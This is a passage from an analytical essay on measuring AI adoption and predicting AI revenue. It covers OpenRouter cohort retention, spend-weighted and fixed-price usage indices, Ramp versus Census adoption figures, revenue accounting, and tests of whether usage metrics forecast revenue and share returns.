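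Yet the two groups' predicted retention after the trial looked very similar. The company contacted trial customers about twice as often, and they responded more strongly to its marketing, which made up for their lower loyalty. An analyst who compared only the retention curves would have missed how much effort went into keeping the trial customers. The same could happen at an AI company that sends its former trial users reminders and special offers.

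Price discounts can have a similar effect. Datta and colleagues cite Lewis (2006), which followed 1,578 subscribers to a metropolitan newspaper. About 70% of those who joined at full price renewed, compared with about 35% of those who joined at $1 off the weekly price, which averaged $2.40. The full-price subscribers had contacted the newspaper themselves, so they were probably keener to begin with. But among subscribers who received a discount, renewal also fell as the discount grew.

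Lewis found the same pattern among 2,862 customers of an online grocer. About 40% of those who paid full price for their first order bought again, compared with fewer than 25% of those who used a $10 discount. The grocer gave out the discounts at random, but Lewis could see only the recipients who used them. The discount may therefore have attracted less interested customers without making anyone less loyal.

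*Long Run Effects of Promotion Depth on New versus Established Customers* (Anderson and Simester, 2004) found that deeper catalogue discounts attracted more first-time buyers, and that those customers bought more often afterwards. Among established customers, deeper discounts reduced later purchases. A forecaster therefore can't assume that every discount attracts people who will leave, and should examine new and existing customers separately.

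A promotion may lower the retention rate but still leave a company with more customers who stay. Suppose 100 people would sign up at full price and 40 would stay. If a discount brings in 200 people and 60 stay, retention falls from 40% to 30%, but the company keeps 20 more customers.

### Retention on OpenRouter

Most people who try a model on OpenRouter soon stop using it. Tunguz estimates from the charts in Aubakirova and colleagues' study that a model typically loses 60–70% of its users within the first month.

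A few early cohorts lasted much longer. Aubakirova and colleagues found that about 40% of the people who started using Claude 4 Sonnet in May 2025, or Gemini 2.5 Pro in June, were still active in the fifth month. Later cohorts for the same models shrank much faster. Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 4 Maverick had no cohort with unusually high retention. The researchers' explanation, which they call the "Glass Slipper" effect, is that a new model sometimes solves a problem that no earlier model could. The developers who needed that solution build their systems around the model and have little reason to leave.

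Three of the study's five authors work for OpenRouter and two for Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), a venture-capital firm. Both companies stand to gain if investors believe that AI products can keep their users. *The Cinderella “Glass Slipper” Effect* (Aubakirova, 2025), a16z's own account, suggests that founders use such loyal cohorts in their pitches to investors. It also gives slightly different figures, almost 35% for Gemini in the fifth month and roughly 40% for Claude in the fourth. But the study also reports the models that kept almost no users, which makes it more credible than a list of successes.

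The explanation for the June cohort's high retention is less certain than the retention figures. Gemini 2.5 Pro first came out on 25 March 2025, according to Borri and colleagues' release calendar, nearly three months before most of the June cohort could have started. If OpenRouter listed a later version as a separate model, some of June's "new" users may have been using Gemini since March. People who had already lost interest would be missing from the cohort, so its retention would look unusually high.

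People who try a model early may also be more committed to AI in general. Borri and colleagues looked separately at seasoned accounts, which had at least 13 weeks of history, eight active weeks and 20 requests before they tried a given model. In the twelfth week after first use, 6.9% of them were using the model, compared with 4.4% of other accounts. Experience probably explains only part of the difference between the best cohorts and the later ones, because that difference is much larger.

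Borri and colleagues pooled far more cohorts, from January 2024 to January 2026. They followed accounts using a developer's models for the first time, from about 500,000 for Anthropic to 2.1 million for DeepSeek. Across five developers, 41–58% of new accounts came back at least once within twelve weeks, but only 6–13% were active in the twelfth week. DeepSeek kept the largest share of its new accounts for the first five weeks, and Anthropic kept the largest share after that. Anthropic's rate in the twelfth week was 12.8%, double Meta's 6.4%.

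These figures differ greatly from the 40% in the a16z study partly because the two studies count activity differently. Aubakirova and colleagues count someone who was active at any time in a month. Borri and colleagues count an account as retained in a given week if it was active in that week or any later week up to the twelfth, so their final figure covers a single week. If accounts used a model in a random quarter of weeks and never changed their habits, about 97% would count as retained in the first week but only 25% in the twelfth. Some of the steep decline in the published curves therefore comes from people who were between visits.

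The cohorts also differ. The 40% figures describe the most successful launches, while Borri and colleagues pool successful and unsuccessful ones. A forecaster who has no reason to expect an exceptional launch should start from the pooled figures.

Some people also return after several months away. Several DeepSeek cohorts grew again after initially losing users. The April 2025 cohort for its R1 model did so around the third month. Aubakirova and colleagues suggest that these users tried rival models and found that DeepSeek suited them better. A price change or a project that needed the model only occasionally could produce the same rise, so the curve is weak evidence for their explanation.

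### Leaving a model without leaving AI

Retention for a single model can be very low even when people keep using AI. In Borri and colleagues' data, about 5% of accounts that tried a model were using it in the twelfth week, whether or not its developer had published the weights. The rate was 6–13% for all of a developer's models together, so at least some of the people who left one model had moved to another from the same developer.

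The average OpenRouter account uses more than five models, but only 30% of accounts use five or more, and about 40% use just one. Some of the single-model accounts will belong to people who tried OpenRouter once. Half of all accounts were active on three days or fewer.

New releases also replace popular models quickly. On average, only 35% of the ten most-used models by tokens were still in the top ten twelve weeks later, compared with 85% of the top ten developers. To tell whether people are giving up AI, an analyst would therefore need to follow them across all the models and services they use. OpenRouter can follow customers only within its own service, and a customer who leaves may have started buying directly from OpenAI or Anthropic.

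### Scripts and unused subscriptions

Automated accounts can make long-term retention look better than it is, because a script keeps running until somebody turns it off. Suppose a cohort contains 970 people, of whom 70% stay each month, and 30 scripts that run every day. After a year, about 13 people and all 30 scripts remain. Scripts were 3% of the original cohort but are now about 70% of the accounts still active. Some scripts may be doing valuable work, so the analyst should put them in a separate row of the table instead of deleting them.

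Subscriptions can also continue after people stop using a product. If 800 of 1,000 subscribers are still paying in the sixth month but only 500 of them use the product that month, retention is 80% by payment and 50% by use. The 300 idle subscribers bring in revenue now but may soon cancel.

The television study supports treating idle subscribers as a warning sign. Datta and colleagues found that customers who used the service more were more likely to keep it, and that this link was stronger among those who had started with a free trial. They measured use by how often customers changed channels. An AI company could count the days on which a subscriber completed a task.

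Idle users are harder to detect under business contracts, because an employer that renews counts as one retained customer no matter how many of its staff have stopped using the product. The provider should record contracts, seats and active employees separately.

### Counting customers or counting use

A retention table can count the customers who remain or the amount they use. The second measure is:

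usage retention = cohort's tokens in a later period / cohort's tokens in its first full period

Usage retention can exceed 100%, because the remaining customers may use more than the whole cohort did at first. If 30% of customers stay and each uses five times the cohort's original average, usage retention is 150%. After the GPT-5.6 promotion, for example, most customers left but total use rose.

Large differences between customers make such results likely. In Borri and colleagues' data, the average OpenRouter account used 15.9 million tokens over its recorded life, about 55 times as many as the median account. The actual gap is larger, because the average was calculated with the most extreme accounts capped. An account at the 90th percentile used as many tokens as 78 median accounts, so losing it would reduce usage retention by about as much as losing all 78.

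Because usage retention counts tokens, it can also rise when the remaining customers switch from short questions to coding agents. An analyst can check for this by also tracking tasks completed or the number of days each customer was active.

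## Weighting use by what is paid for it

A retention table that counts tokens gives the same weight to a million tokens from the cheapest model as to a million from the most expensive. A spend-weighted measure counts use by the money paid for it, so cheap tokens count for less and free ones count for nothing.

Weighting use by what is paid for it gives more weight to use that someone valued enough to spend money on. A person who pays $20 a month for a chatbot has decided that it is worth more to them than anything else the $20 would buy, while a free account provides no such evidence. Payment also makes use more expensive to fake. A reseller can open 1,000 free accounts for almost nothing, but 1,000 subscriptions would cost $20,000 a month.

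This reasoning works only if the person who chose the use paid with their own money and didn't get it back. Employers paid for tokenmaxxing without choosing the individual requests, and more than half of the money in x402 payments went back to the sender or stayed in a closed group of wallets.

### Gross spending, net spending and a fixed-price index

Gross spending values every token at its list price. Net spending subtracts discounts and credits, which leaves what customers actually paid. A fixed-price index measures how much use grew by valuing both periods' tokens at the same prices:

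fixed-price index = Σ (old price × new tokens) / Σ (old price × old tokens)

Suppose a company sells two models, cuts both prices and sees use of both rise. Prices are per million tokens.

| | Old price | Old tokens | New price | New tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Premium model | $10.00 | 100 million | $5.00 | 150 million |
| Budget model | $1.00 | 100 million | $0.40 | 450 million |

Tokens triple, from 200 million to 600 million, while gross spending falls by 15%, from $1,100 to $930. If customers cover $130 of that with credits, net spending falls by 27%. At the old prices, the 600 million tokens would have cost $1,950, so the fixed-price index is 1,950/1,100, or 1.77. Use grew by 77% on this measure, much less than the token count, because most of the extra tokens came from the budget model.

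The index also helps to explain why the average price fell by 72%, from $5.50 to $1.55 per million tokens. Price cuts made the new tokens 52% cheaper than they would have been at the old prices, and the shift towards the budget model accounts for the rest of the fall.

Using the new prices for both periods instead would give growth of 72%. The two results are close here, but they can differ widely when one model's price falls much further than another's. Economists often take the geometric mean of the two.

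Many published "spending" figures do not subtract discounts. Vercel, whose gateway passes requests from applications to many companies' models, values every request at list price (*DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume, cost per token falls 13.6%*, 2026). Databricks, a data software company, does the same for its "wallet share" and notes that this is not what it bills. Vercel began selling GPT-5.6 Sol at half price in August, so valuing those requests at list price would give a figure twice what customers paid.

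In July, Vercel's token volume grew by 59% and gross spending by 37%, so the average price per token fell by about 14%. If the mix of models had stayed the same as in June, the average price would have been almost unchanged. A fixed-price index would therefore have risen by about 37%, the same as spending. The rest of the token growth came from a shift towards cheaper models.

Keeping prices fixed for longer is difficult because customers change models so quickly. In July, 81% of the tokens passing through Vercel's gateway went to models that had not been there six months earlier, so those models have no January price. Statisticians handle this by comparing each month with the one before and multiplying the ratios. If the index rises by 10% in February and 20% in March, the two-month increase is 1.1 × 1.2 − 1, or 32%. The index still doesn't capture improvements in quality, so it doesn't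 change when a better model replaces an older one at the same price.

### Token share and dollar share by company

Anthropic received 65% of gross spending on Vercel's gateway in July but processed only 30% of the tokens. DeepSeek's share of tokens rose from under 1% in April to 17% in May, while its share of spending stayed near 1%, according to Vercel's *DeepSeek enters the fight for token volume, Anthropic continues to dominate spend* (2026). By July, DeepSeek processed about a quarter of the tokens, but its share of spending had barely changed.

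Shares of tokens and spending can also move in opposite directions. In June 2026, OpenAI's share of tokens fell from 12.5% to 10.3% while its share of spending rose from 13.3% to 16.1% (Vercel, 2026). Customers sent OpenAI a smaller share of their tokens but chose its more expensive models.

OpenRouter shows a similar gap between token share and dollar share. Codesota, a small website that tracks AI models, estimates the dollar shares from catalogue prices in *One year of OpenRouter* (2026), which covers the four weeks to mid-April 2026.

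| Company | Share of tokens | Estimated share of dollars |
|---|---|---|
| Google | 13.3% | 7.0% |
| Xiaomi | 13.0% | 9.0% |
| Alibaba (Qwen) | 12.7% | 4.6% |
| Anthropic | 12.3% | 46.3% |
| OpenAI | 9.8% | 24.2% |
| MiniMax | 9.5% | 2.1% |
| DeepSeek | 6.3% | 0.9% |

Every figure in the dollar column is slightly too high. The companies that Codesota names account for only 89% of the tokens, but their dollar shares add up to 100%, so the estimate assigns no dollar value to the remaining 11%. If those tokens cost as much on average as the named companies' tokens, Anthropic's share would be about 41%.

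Cached text may be a larger problem. Codesota puts Anthropic's average price at $7.95 per million tokens, but Fortune (2026) reports that Ramp's corporate-card customers were paying Anthropic about 90 cents per million in early September. Claude Opus listed at $5 per million input tokens in both April and August, so price cuts can't explain much of the gap. Caching can probably explain much of it, because cached text costs a tenth as much as uncached text. If Codesota priced cached text at the full rate, it overstated spending most for the companies whose models do the most agent work.

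Neither gateway is typical of the market. According to Michigan Public's *AI tokens could become the kilowatt-hour of the AI age* (2026), businesses worried about their bills use OpenRouter to compare prices and move simple tasks to cheaper models, so OpenRouter's data probably overstate how much of the world's AI use goes to budget models.

Dollar weighting can show which cheap models people are starting to use for well-paid work. Open-weight models, whose files anyone can download and run, went from 11% of Vercel's tokens in April to 29% in June, but their share of spending stayed below 4%. That share more than doubled to 8.6% in July, entirely because of new models by Moonshot and Z.ai, which cost more than eleven times as much per token as DeepSeek's. *Open-Weight AI Models Seize Token Lead* (Vaughan-Nichols, 2026) reports that by August, open-weight models had 56% of tokens and 14% of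 estimated spending. Someone tracking only tokens would have seen steady growth since April and missed the change in July.

A company's share of spending can also fall while its revenue rises. If a market grows tenfold and one model's share drops from 20% to 4%, the model's revenue doubles. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026), which studies how quickly AI models lose their value, uses shares of revenue for this reason and treats the market's growth separately.

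### Concentration among model makers

Borri and colleagues have better data on spending, because OpenRouter gave them the amount charged for each request. They measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which squares each company's percentage share and adds the squares. A monopoly scores 10,000 and ten equal companies score 1,000. Dividing 10,000 by the score gives the number of equal-sized companies that would produce it.

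| Model makers, weighted by | January 2024 | April 2026 | Change | Equivalent number of equal companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens | 1,509 | 1,117 | −26% | From 6.6 to 9.0 |
| Dollars | 1,996 | 3,436 | +72% | From 5.0 to 2.9 |

The market became more competitive when measured in tokens, but in dollars it came to resemble a market with only three companies. A regulator or investor would reach opposite conclusions from the two rows. Concentration among individual models, measured in dollars, hardly changed (976 to 959). Customers were spreading their money across models about as widely as before, but more of those models came from a few companies.

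The size of the increase is less certain than its direction. Each column covers a single week, and OpenRouter handled only 11.4 billion tokens in the first, so a few large customers could have determined the starting level.

### Businesses that pay and businesses that report using AI

Spending can also measure how many businesses have adopted AI. Kharazian (2026), in *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1*, the November update of the Ramp AI Index, reports that 56.8% of businesses on Ramp paid for an AI product or service in October. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) gives a much lower figure from the Bureau's survey, in which between 17% and 20% of businesses used AI from December 2025 to May 2026. By December 2026, Fortune was reporting a Census figure of about a quarter.

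| | Ramp AI Index | Census Bureau survey |
|---|---|---|
| Businesses covered | More than 85,000 Ramp customers | A nationally representative sample |
| What counts as adoption | Any payment for AI during the month | Reported use in a business function in the past two weeks |
| Latest value | 56.8% (October 2026) | About 25% (reported in December 2026) |
| What it misses | Free tools and purchases made outside Ramp | Use that the person answering doesn't know about |

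The sample sizes and definitions come from *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026), a comparison by an AI investor. Benaich warns against treating the two percentages as competing estimates of the same adoption rate.

The mix of businesses in Ramp's sample could explain the whole gap. Suppose 70% of technology firms and 20% of other firms pay for AI. If technology firms make up 70% of a card company's customers but only 10% of the economy, the card company would report 55% adoption and a national survey would find 25%. These shares are invented, but the two real figures could likewise both be accurate for the businesses they cover.

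Some readers nevertheless treat Ramp's figure as a national one. The St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) says that "more than half of all businesses" paid for AI in September. That figure appears to come from Ramp, whose index was 55.9% that month.

Until November 2025, the Census survey asked about AI used in "producing goods or services". It now asks about "any of its business functions" (Federal Reserve, 2026). A firm that used AI only for its accounts might have answered no to the old question and yes to the new one. An analyst who calculated growth across this change would count some of the effect of the new wording as new adoption.

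Both measures also count a firm with one user the same as a firm with thousands. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census working paper, found that 18% of firms used AI between November 2025 and January 2026, but those firms employed 32% of workers. In another survey at about the same time, 41% of people said they used generative AI for work (Allen, *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, 2026).

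Comparing the last two figures gives a rough minimum for AI use that employers don't report. Even if every employee of the adopting firms used AI, that would account for only 32% of workers. At least another 9% must use it at organisations that told the Census Bureau they did not, or that its survey does not cover. The real share is probably higher, since few firms have every employee using AI. The surveys differ in their questions and respondents, so the 9% is only approximate, but it fits Epoch AI's finding that many workers use free tools or personal subscriptions on their own initiative. Ramp's index would also miss this use unless an employee put the subscription on a company card, though it does include firms that pay for subscriptions nobody uses.

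### A few customers dominate the dollars

Spending is much more concentrated than adoption. Among businesses on Ramp, 1% account for 80% of spending on OpenAI and Anthropic. The median business in that top 1% spends $10,200 per employee per month on AI, compared with $16.32 for the median business overall. In a dollar-weighted measure, one employee at the first business counts as much as 625 at the second.

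A dollar-weighted index can rise sharply while most businesses change very little. Engineering teams made up 72% of the spending that Ramp could assign to a department in October. Growth in the index could come almost entirely from programmers at a few companies, and such growth would be a poor basis for forecasting AI's effect on hospitals or shops.

Anthropic's stock market filing reports 11,900 customers above $100,000. Together they must spend at least $1.19 billion, but the total could be many times that, because the threshold doesn't show how much the largest customers pay. To see how much revenue depends on a few accounts, an investor would need the share of revenue from the ten or hundred largest customers. The number of customers above a threshold can also grow while existing ones cut back, so it can't replace a retention rate that compares the same customers' spending a year apart.

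### Customers who spend a supplier's or investor's money

Kharazian reports that the top 1% consists largely of technology, finance and technical services companies backed by venture capital. Some may be paying for AI with investors' money. Their use may still be genuine, but it could fall quickly if investors became more cautious. Because the companies are in similar businesses and depend on similar investors, many of them could cut back at once.

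The evidence is weaker still if the investor is also the supplier. Suppose a model developer invests $50 million in a start-up, which then spends $20 million of it on the developer's models. The developer reports $20 million of revenue, although no outside customer has paid for anything yet. If the start-up later makes $4 million in sales, that could cover only a fifth of its AI bill, and the other $16 million would depend on further investment.

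The same problem occurs one step further up the supply chain, where Amazon and Google have both invested in Anthropic and sell it computing power. Part of the revenue they earn from Anthropic may therefore be money they invested in it, although Anthropic also has paying customers and other investors.

An analyst can detect credits by checking how much of an invoice the customer paid in cash. This check misses a supplier's investment in the customer, because a start-up funded by its supplier still pays the bill in cash. The analyst also has to find out where that cash came from.

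### Prepaid contracts and gross or net revenue

Revenue from prepaid contracts can overstate use because customers pay before they use the service. Suppose a customer pays $12 million in advance for a year of AI services and uses only $8 million worth. The provider normally records revenue as the customer uses the service, but if the customer can't get a refund, it eventually records the unused $4 million too. Revenue for the year then overstates use by half, and the customer may sign a much smaller contract next time. Signed commitments are a weaker indicator than revenue, since they include services that nobody has yet used or paid for.

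Two companies can also report different revenue from identical sales. Suppose a customer pays a cloud company $100 for access to a model, and the cloud company keeps $25 and passes $75 to the developer. The developer reports $100 of revenue and a $25 cost if it counts as the seller, or $75 of revenue if the cloud company does. Under accounting rules, the seller is whichever company controls the service before the customer receives it. The developer's profit is the same either way, but the first method makes its revenue a third higher. An analyst has to convert two developers' revenue to the same basis before comparing them.

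OpenRouter is an extreme case, since its customers pay each developer's posted price plus a small fee to OpenRouter. *OpenRouter growing 29% MoM at $140M/year*, Asplund's estimate for the research firm Sacra, puts OpenRouter's annualised revenue at $140 million in July 2026. If that figure consists only of fees, and the fees average 5%, customers were paying about $2.9 billion a year through the service. OpenRouter's revenue would then understate its customers' AI spending by a factor of about 20.

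Asplund's growth figures also show why an analyst should check that tokens, prices and revenue are consistent. According to the article, token volume had nearly tripled since March and revenue per token had fallen by about 60%. Together, those changes would raise revenue by at most 20%, whereas growth of 29% a month for four months would raise it by about 177%. The figures can't all describe the same period, though they may cover different ones.

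### Falling prices and rising use

Spending can stay almost flat while use rises quickly. Among businesses on Ramp, the average price per million tokens fell 21% in a month, according to Kharazian's November update. Their spending on tokens rose only 2.1% at OpenAI and 0.5% at Anthropic in October. If the price change covers the same month and applies to both companies, these businesses bought about 28% more tokens. The small rise in spending is the right figure to focus on when forecasting the two companies' revenue, but it probably doesn't mean that businesses stopped expanding their use of AI.

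The price had been falling for some time. Fortune reports that Ramp's average price dropped from a peak of $1.15 per million tokens in March to $0.68 by early September. Kitson (2026), in *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time*, reports that the average price on Vercel's gateway fell by 23.2% in August alone. Neither average distinguishes price cuts from customers switching to cheaper models, so neither can replace a fixed-price index.

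Average prices can also understate how far prices have fallen when use shifts towards more expensive models. In Borri and colleagues' data, the average price paid per token roughly halved between January 2024 and April 2026, while closed models, whose developers keep the weights private, grew from 16% of tokens to 52%. Closed models cost several times as much as open-weight ones, so this shift should have raised the average. The halved average and each group's shares of tokens and dollars together imply that prices fell by roughly three-quarters for both closed and open-weight models.

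Earlier research found that the average price per token was roughly constant, but it used list prices rather than the prices customers paid. Borri and colleagues also used more detailed data to repeat Demirer and colleagues' preferred estimate of how token use responds to price. The estimated elasticity changed from −1.11 to +0.28, which was not statistically different from zero. This makes it even less clear whether a host that cuts its price will gain or lose revenue.

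### The value of use that nobody pays for

Weighting use by spending leaves out most of ChatGPT's users, who pay nothing. Counting the advertising revenue they bring in, about $2 a year each, would help only a little, because a student who learns calculus from a free chatbot may gain far more than that. Spending measures what a company can collect, which can be a small part of what users would lose if the service disappeared.

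Consumer surplus is the difference between what a service is worth to its users and what they pay for it. If a chatbot is worth $50 a month to someone, their surplus is $50 on the free tier and $30 on a $20 plan. The economists Avinash Collis and Erik Brynjolfsson estimate consumer surplus by asking people how much money they would accept to give up a service. In a 2025 Wall Street Journal article, they put the surplus from generative AI in the United States at $97 billion for 2024.

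In this kind of survey, each participant chooses between keeping a service for a month and giving it up for a stated sum, which the researchers vary at random. If 20% of users would accept $10, 50% would accept $50 and 80% would accept $200, the median value is $50 a month. To discourage careless answers, researchers can tell participants that they will carry out some of the choices, paying people who chose to give up the service and checking that they stop using it.

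The total depends on the average rather than the median, so a few people who value the service highly can account for most of it. In the example, 20% of users refused $200, but the survey doesn't show how much more they would want, so the average depends on what we assume for them. If we use the middle of each range for everyone else, the average is about $108 when those users are assumed to value the service at $300, and about $248 when they are assumed to value it at $1,000.

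The terms of the offer also affect the estimate. People usually demand more to give up something they have than they would pay to get it, so asking what they would pay would produce a lower figure. Someone might accept $5 to give up ChatGPT alone, because they can switch to Gemini, but want $100 to give up every AI service. Adding up separate estimates for each chatbot would therefore miss the value of having any of them. A month is also too short for people to find other ways of doing their work, which could make the service seem more valuable than it would be over several years.

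The method also doesn't measure every effect on the economy. A worker may want little money to give up a tool that saves their employer a great deal, and a student may want a lot to give up one that does their homework, even if they learn less by using it.

Consumer surplus is no better than a user count at separating lasting from temporary use. A person on a free year of a premium plan would report what the premium plan is worth to them, although they may drop to the free tier when the year ends. Researchers could also ask such people what the free tier is worth to them, which would be a better guide to the benefit that remains after the offer expires.

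## Testing which measures predict revenue and economic effects

Cohort retention and spend-weighted measures exclude some of the activity that will stop when its incentive ends, so they should forecast revenue better than counts of users or tokens. Testing this requires comparing the forecasts with actual revenue. A measure that describes present use well may still add nothing to a forecast, for example if the company's past revenue already contains the same information.

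### What a fair test needs

The tester should name the outcome and the time horizon in advance. A claim such as "growth in paying users this quarter predicts revenue growth four quarters from now" can be proved wrong, whereas "adoption predicts success" is too vague to test. Revenue, share prices and national productivity need separate tests, because a measure may predict one and not the others.

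The forecast should also use figures as first published, because trackers and statistical agencies revise their numbers. A forecaster working in March doesn't have the corrected February figure that appears in June.

Finally, the measure has to beat a forecast based on the outcome's own past. Fast-growing companies often keep growing fast for a while, so almost anything that has been rising alongside revenue will seem to predict it. A regression can separate the two:

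y(t+h) = a + b·y(t) + c·x(t) + error

Here y is growth in the outcome, x is growth in the adoption measure and h is the horizon. Setting c to zero gives the benchmark, which uses only the outcome's past. Adding a variable never worsens a regression's fit to the data behind it, so a good fit proves little. The tester should estimate a, b and c from earlier periods, forecast later ones and compare the errors:

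improvement = 1 − (sum of squared errors with x) / (sum of squared errors without x)

Suppose a company's growth slows just after a large giveaway, and an analyst has three ways of forecasting it.

| Quarter | Actual revenue growth | Forecast from past revenue | Adding user growth | Adding retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 12% | 13% | 11% |
| 2 | 8% | 10% | 11% | 8% |
| 3 | 6% | 8% | 10% | 7% |
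| 4 | 3% | 6% | 8% | 4% |
| Sum of squared errors | – | 21 | 59 | 3 |

Retention improves the forecast by 86%. User growth nearly triples the squared error, because the giveaway brought in people who never paid. Four quarters at one company would be far too little evidence in practice. When forecasting a year ahead, even three years of data contain only three non-overlapping outcomes, so a convincing test needs many companies.

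Spending is hard to test as a predictor of revenue because a company's revenue is its customers' spending, so a spend-weighted measure of the use of its products mostly repeats y(t). Corporate card data can still help because it arrives before the company reports its results, but it provides an early estimate of current revenue rather than a forecast.

Retention can add information that past revenue leaves out. Suppose two chatbot companies each have a million subscribers paying $20 a month, and neither has grown for a year. One loses 3% of its subscribers every month and replaces them. The other loses 15% and replaces them with the help of discounts. Their revenue histories are identical, so the benchmark gives both the same forecast. If both stopped adding subscribers, after a year the first would be earning $13.9 million a month and the second $2.8 million.

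### Web traffic before and after the 2000 crash

Investors faced a similar problem in the late 1990s, when most internet companies had no profits and analysts judged them partly by their number of visitors. Wong, Trueman and Zhang (2001) tested whether estimates of web traffic helped forecast these companies' revenues between 1998 and 2000. Adding traffic growth improved on forecasts made from past revenues alone.

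Traffic data generally did not improve on professional analysts' revenue forecasts, even though the analysts almost always predicted too little revenue. They had probably already taken the traffic figures into account. Past revenue growth did improve on their forecasts for portals and content sites, but not for online retailers.

Wong and colleagues also found that knowing actual traffic growth in advance would have improved on the analysts' forecasts. Traffic was therefore relevant to revenue, but the available estimates were too inaccurate or too late to be much use. The same could be true of AI apps, where two trackers differed more than threefold on how many people used Doubao before the Lunar New Year campaigns. A company's own user count might predict its revenue even if outsiders' estimates of that count do not.

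An index of internet shares fell by about 45% between February and May 2000. Demers and Lev (2000), in *A Rude Awakening*, examined 84 consumer internet companies before and after the fall. They condensed a set of overlapping traffic statistics into three measures:

- Reach is mainly the number of people who visit a site.
- Stickiness is how long they stay and how many pages they view on each visit.
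- Loyalty is how often each visitor comes back.

They then tested whether these measures explained a company's price-to-sales ratio, its market value divided by its revenue. Companies with greater reach and stickiness had higher ratios in both 1999 and 2000. Loyalty, the closest of the three to retention, was significant only when the regression also included the companies' business alliances.

Demers and Lev concluded that web traffic still mattered to share prices after the crash, contrary to some analysts' claims. This does not show that traffic predicted revenue. A high price-to-sales ratio means investors expected a lot from each dollar of sales, and they may have been wrong about the popular sites in both years.

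Website traffic also did not consistently predict later share returns. In 1999, companies with high traffic in one month tended to have higher share returns in the next, but this relationship disappeared in the first five months of 2000. Demers and Lev suggest that investors had begun to react to traffic figures more quickly. Alternatively, popular sites' shares may have kept rising in 1999 because of the boom and stopped when it ended. A relationship is also harder to detect in five months of data than in the eleven available for 1999.

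Their model was better at identifying which companies' valuations would fall furthest. If a company's price-to-sales ratio in February 2000 was higher than its traffic, finances and alliances could explain, the ratio tended to fall further by May. Some of this pattern would appear even if the model were uninformative, because an unusually high ratio is often partly a temporary fluctuation. But it suggests that comparing a company's price with its traffic was more informative than looking at traffic alone.

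Investors also changed how they valued spending on winning customers. In 1999, companies that spent more on marketing relative to their revenue had higher price-to-sales ratios, as if investors regarded the spending as an investment. In 2000, there was no significant relationship. Investors could similarly value an AI company's giveaways during a boom and stop valuing them a year later.

*Internet Traffic and Portfolio Returns* (Lazer, Lev and Livnat, 2001) reports that companies whose sites had above-median traffic earned significantly higher share returns than those below the median. It suggests that popular sites may have been better at attracting advertisers, or that investors may simply have believed large audiences would prove valuable. Traffic would be a guide to revenue only under the first explanation.

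### Forecasting revenue from customer cohorts

McCarthy, Fader and Hardie (2017), in *Valuing Subscription-Based Businesses Using Publicly Disclosed Customer Data*, forecast revenue by predicting how many customers will join, how long they will stay and how much they will pay. Most companies keep their monthly cohort tables private, but many subscription businesses publish the number of customers they gained and lost each quarter. The method uses those totals to estimate a likely cohort table.

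It estimates what share of each cohort will remain after t months. Without adjustments for seasons and recessions, the formula is:

S(t) = [α / (α + t^c)]^r

The numbers α and r describe how much customers differ in their tendency to leave, and c describes how each customer's tendency changes over time. If α is 10 and both c and r are 1, half the cohort remains after 10 months and a third after 20. Losses slow because the customers most likely to leave go first.

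A second model predicts new customers, including people who left and might return. Adding up the survivors from every cohort gives the total number of customers in each month. Revenue is then:

revenue = average revenue per customer × (customers at start of month + customers at end) / 2

McCarthy and colleagues tested the method on Dish Network, an American satellite television company. For each of 60 dates between 1998 and 2013, they used only the earlier figures to predict the next two years. The model performed well enough for them to base a valuation of Dish on it.

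This is a much stricter test than fitting a curve to the whole history. But it compared predictions of customers gained, lost and remaining with those of two older models of customer behaviour. It therefore doesn't establish that cohort-based forecasts are more accurate than a simple forecast from past revenue. McCarthy and colleagues argue that they should be, because a revenue series doesn't show how many customers a company has to replace or what it costs to replace them.

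The 2008 recession had a larger effect on customers joining and leaving Dish than any seasonal pattern did. McCarthy and colleagues could allow for it because it had already happened. A forecaster applying the method to AI in 2026 has little data on how customers would react to a sharp fall in venture capital, because few businesses were paying for AI during the last one, in 2022 and 2023.

Many AI customers have no contract, so an outsider can't see when they leave. McCarthy and Fader's *Customer-Based Corporate Valuation for Publicly Traded Noncontractual Firms* addresses this problem by applying a similar approach to the online retailers Overstock and Wayfair. Their model has to estimate whether people are still customers, how often they order, and how much they spend. Developers who pay for tokens as needed are more like Wayfair shoppers than Dish subscribers.

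Wayfair was gaining customers but losing $10 on each one, according to the American Statistical Association's *Statistics Sends Strong Signal to Market*, and McCarthy and Fader calculated that its shares were overvalued by 84%. The shares fell 9% the day after the analysis became public, with no other news about the company, according to Emory Business' *New research method evaluates financial health of companies* (2018). The fall suggests that investors found the analysis persuasive, but checking whether it was right would require comparing its forecasts with Wayfair's later orders and cash flow.

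McCarthy told Emory Business that accurate predictions need three years of data, or less if the company discloses a lot about its customers each quarter. ChatGPT has existed longer than that, but its plans, prices and free limits have changed repeatedly. OpenAI also announces total weekly and paying users, but not how many subscribers joined and how many left. If it published both of those counts every quarter, as Dish did, outsiders could start to build this kind of forecast.

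### AI use and later share returns

Yukun Liu and Aleh Tsyvinski found in *Risks and Returns of Cryptocurrency* (2021) that cryptocurrency prices tended to rise in the same periods as user adoption, which they measured partly by active addresses. This relationship is little use to a forecaster, who would need to know future adoption to predict future prices. To predict later returns, Liu and Tsyvinski used past returns and investor attention.

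Liu and Tsyvinski are also two of the three economists behind the study that links OpenRouter's records to share prices. That study, by Borri and colleagues, does look at later returns, in three steps:

1. For each listed US company, they estimate how closely its shares moved with weekly growth in AI use over the previous 13 weeks, after allowing for the market as a whole.
2. They rank the companies by this exposure and divide them into five groups of about 680.
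3. They compare the returns of the most and least exposed groups over the following week, then repeat the process.

Over 108 weeks from March 2024 to March 2026, the most exposed group earned 0.604 percentage points a week more than the least exposed, or about 31 percentage points a year before compounding and trading costs. The 95% interval is 0.24 to 0.97 percentage points a week.

They also repeated the test with indices built from only some accounts or from a single measure. The t-statistic in the table is the estimate divided by its standard error, and researchers usually treat a value above about 2 as statistically significant.

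| Index of AI use | Weekly gap in returns (basis points) | t-statistic |
|---|---|---|
| All accounts: tokens, dollars and users combined | 60.4 | 2.85 |
| Seasoned accounts | 54.0 | 2.11 |
| Other accounts | 31.6 | 1.48 |
| Paid or core accounts | 44.5 | 1.72 |
| New accounts | 18.5 | 0.78 |
| Tokens only | 49.4 | 2.31 |
| Users only | 39.5 | 2.02 |
| Dollars only | 35.5 | 1.46 |

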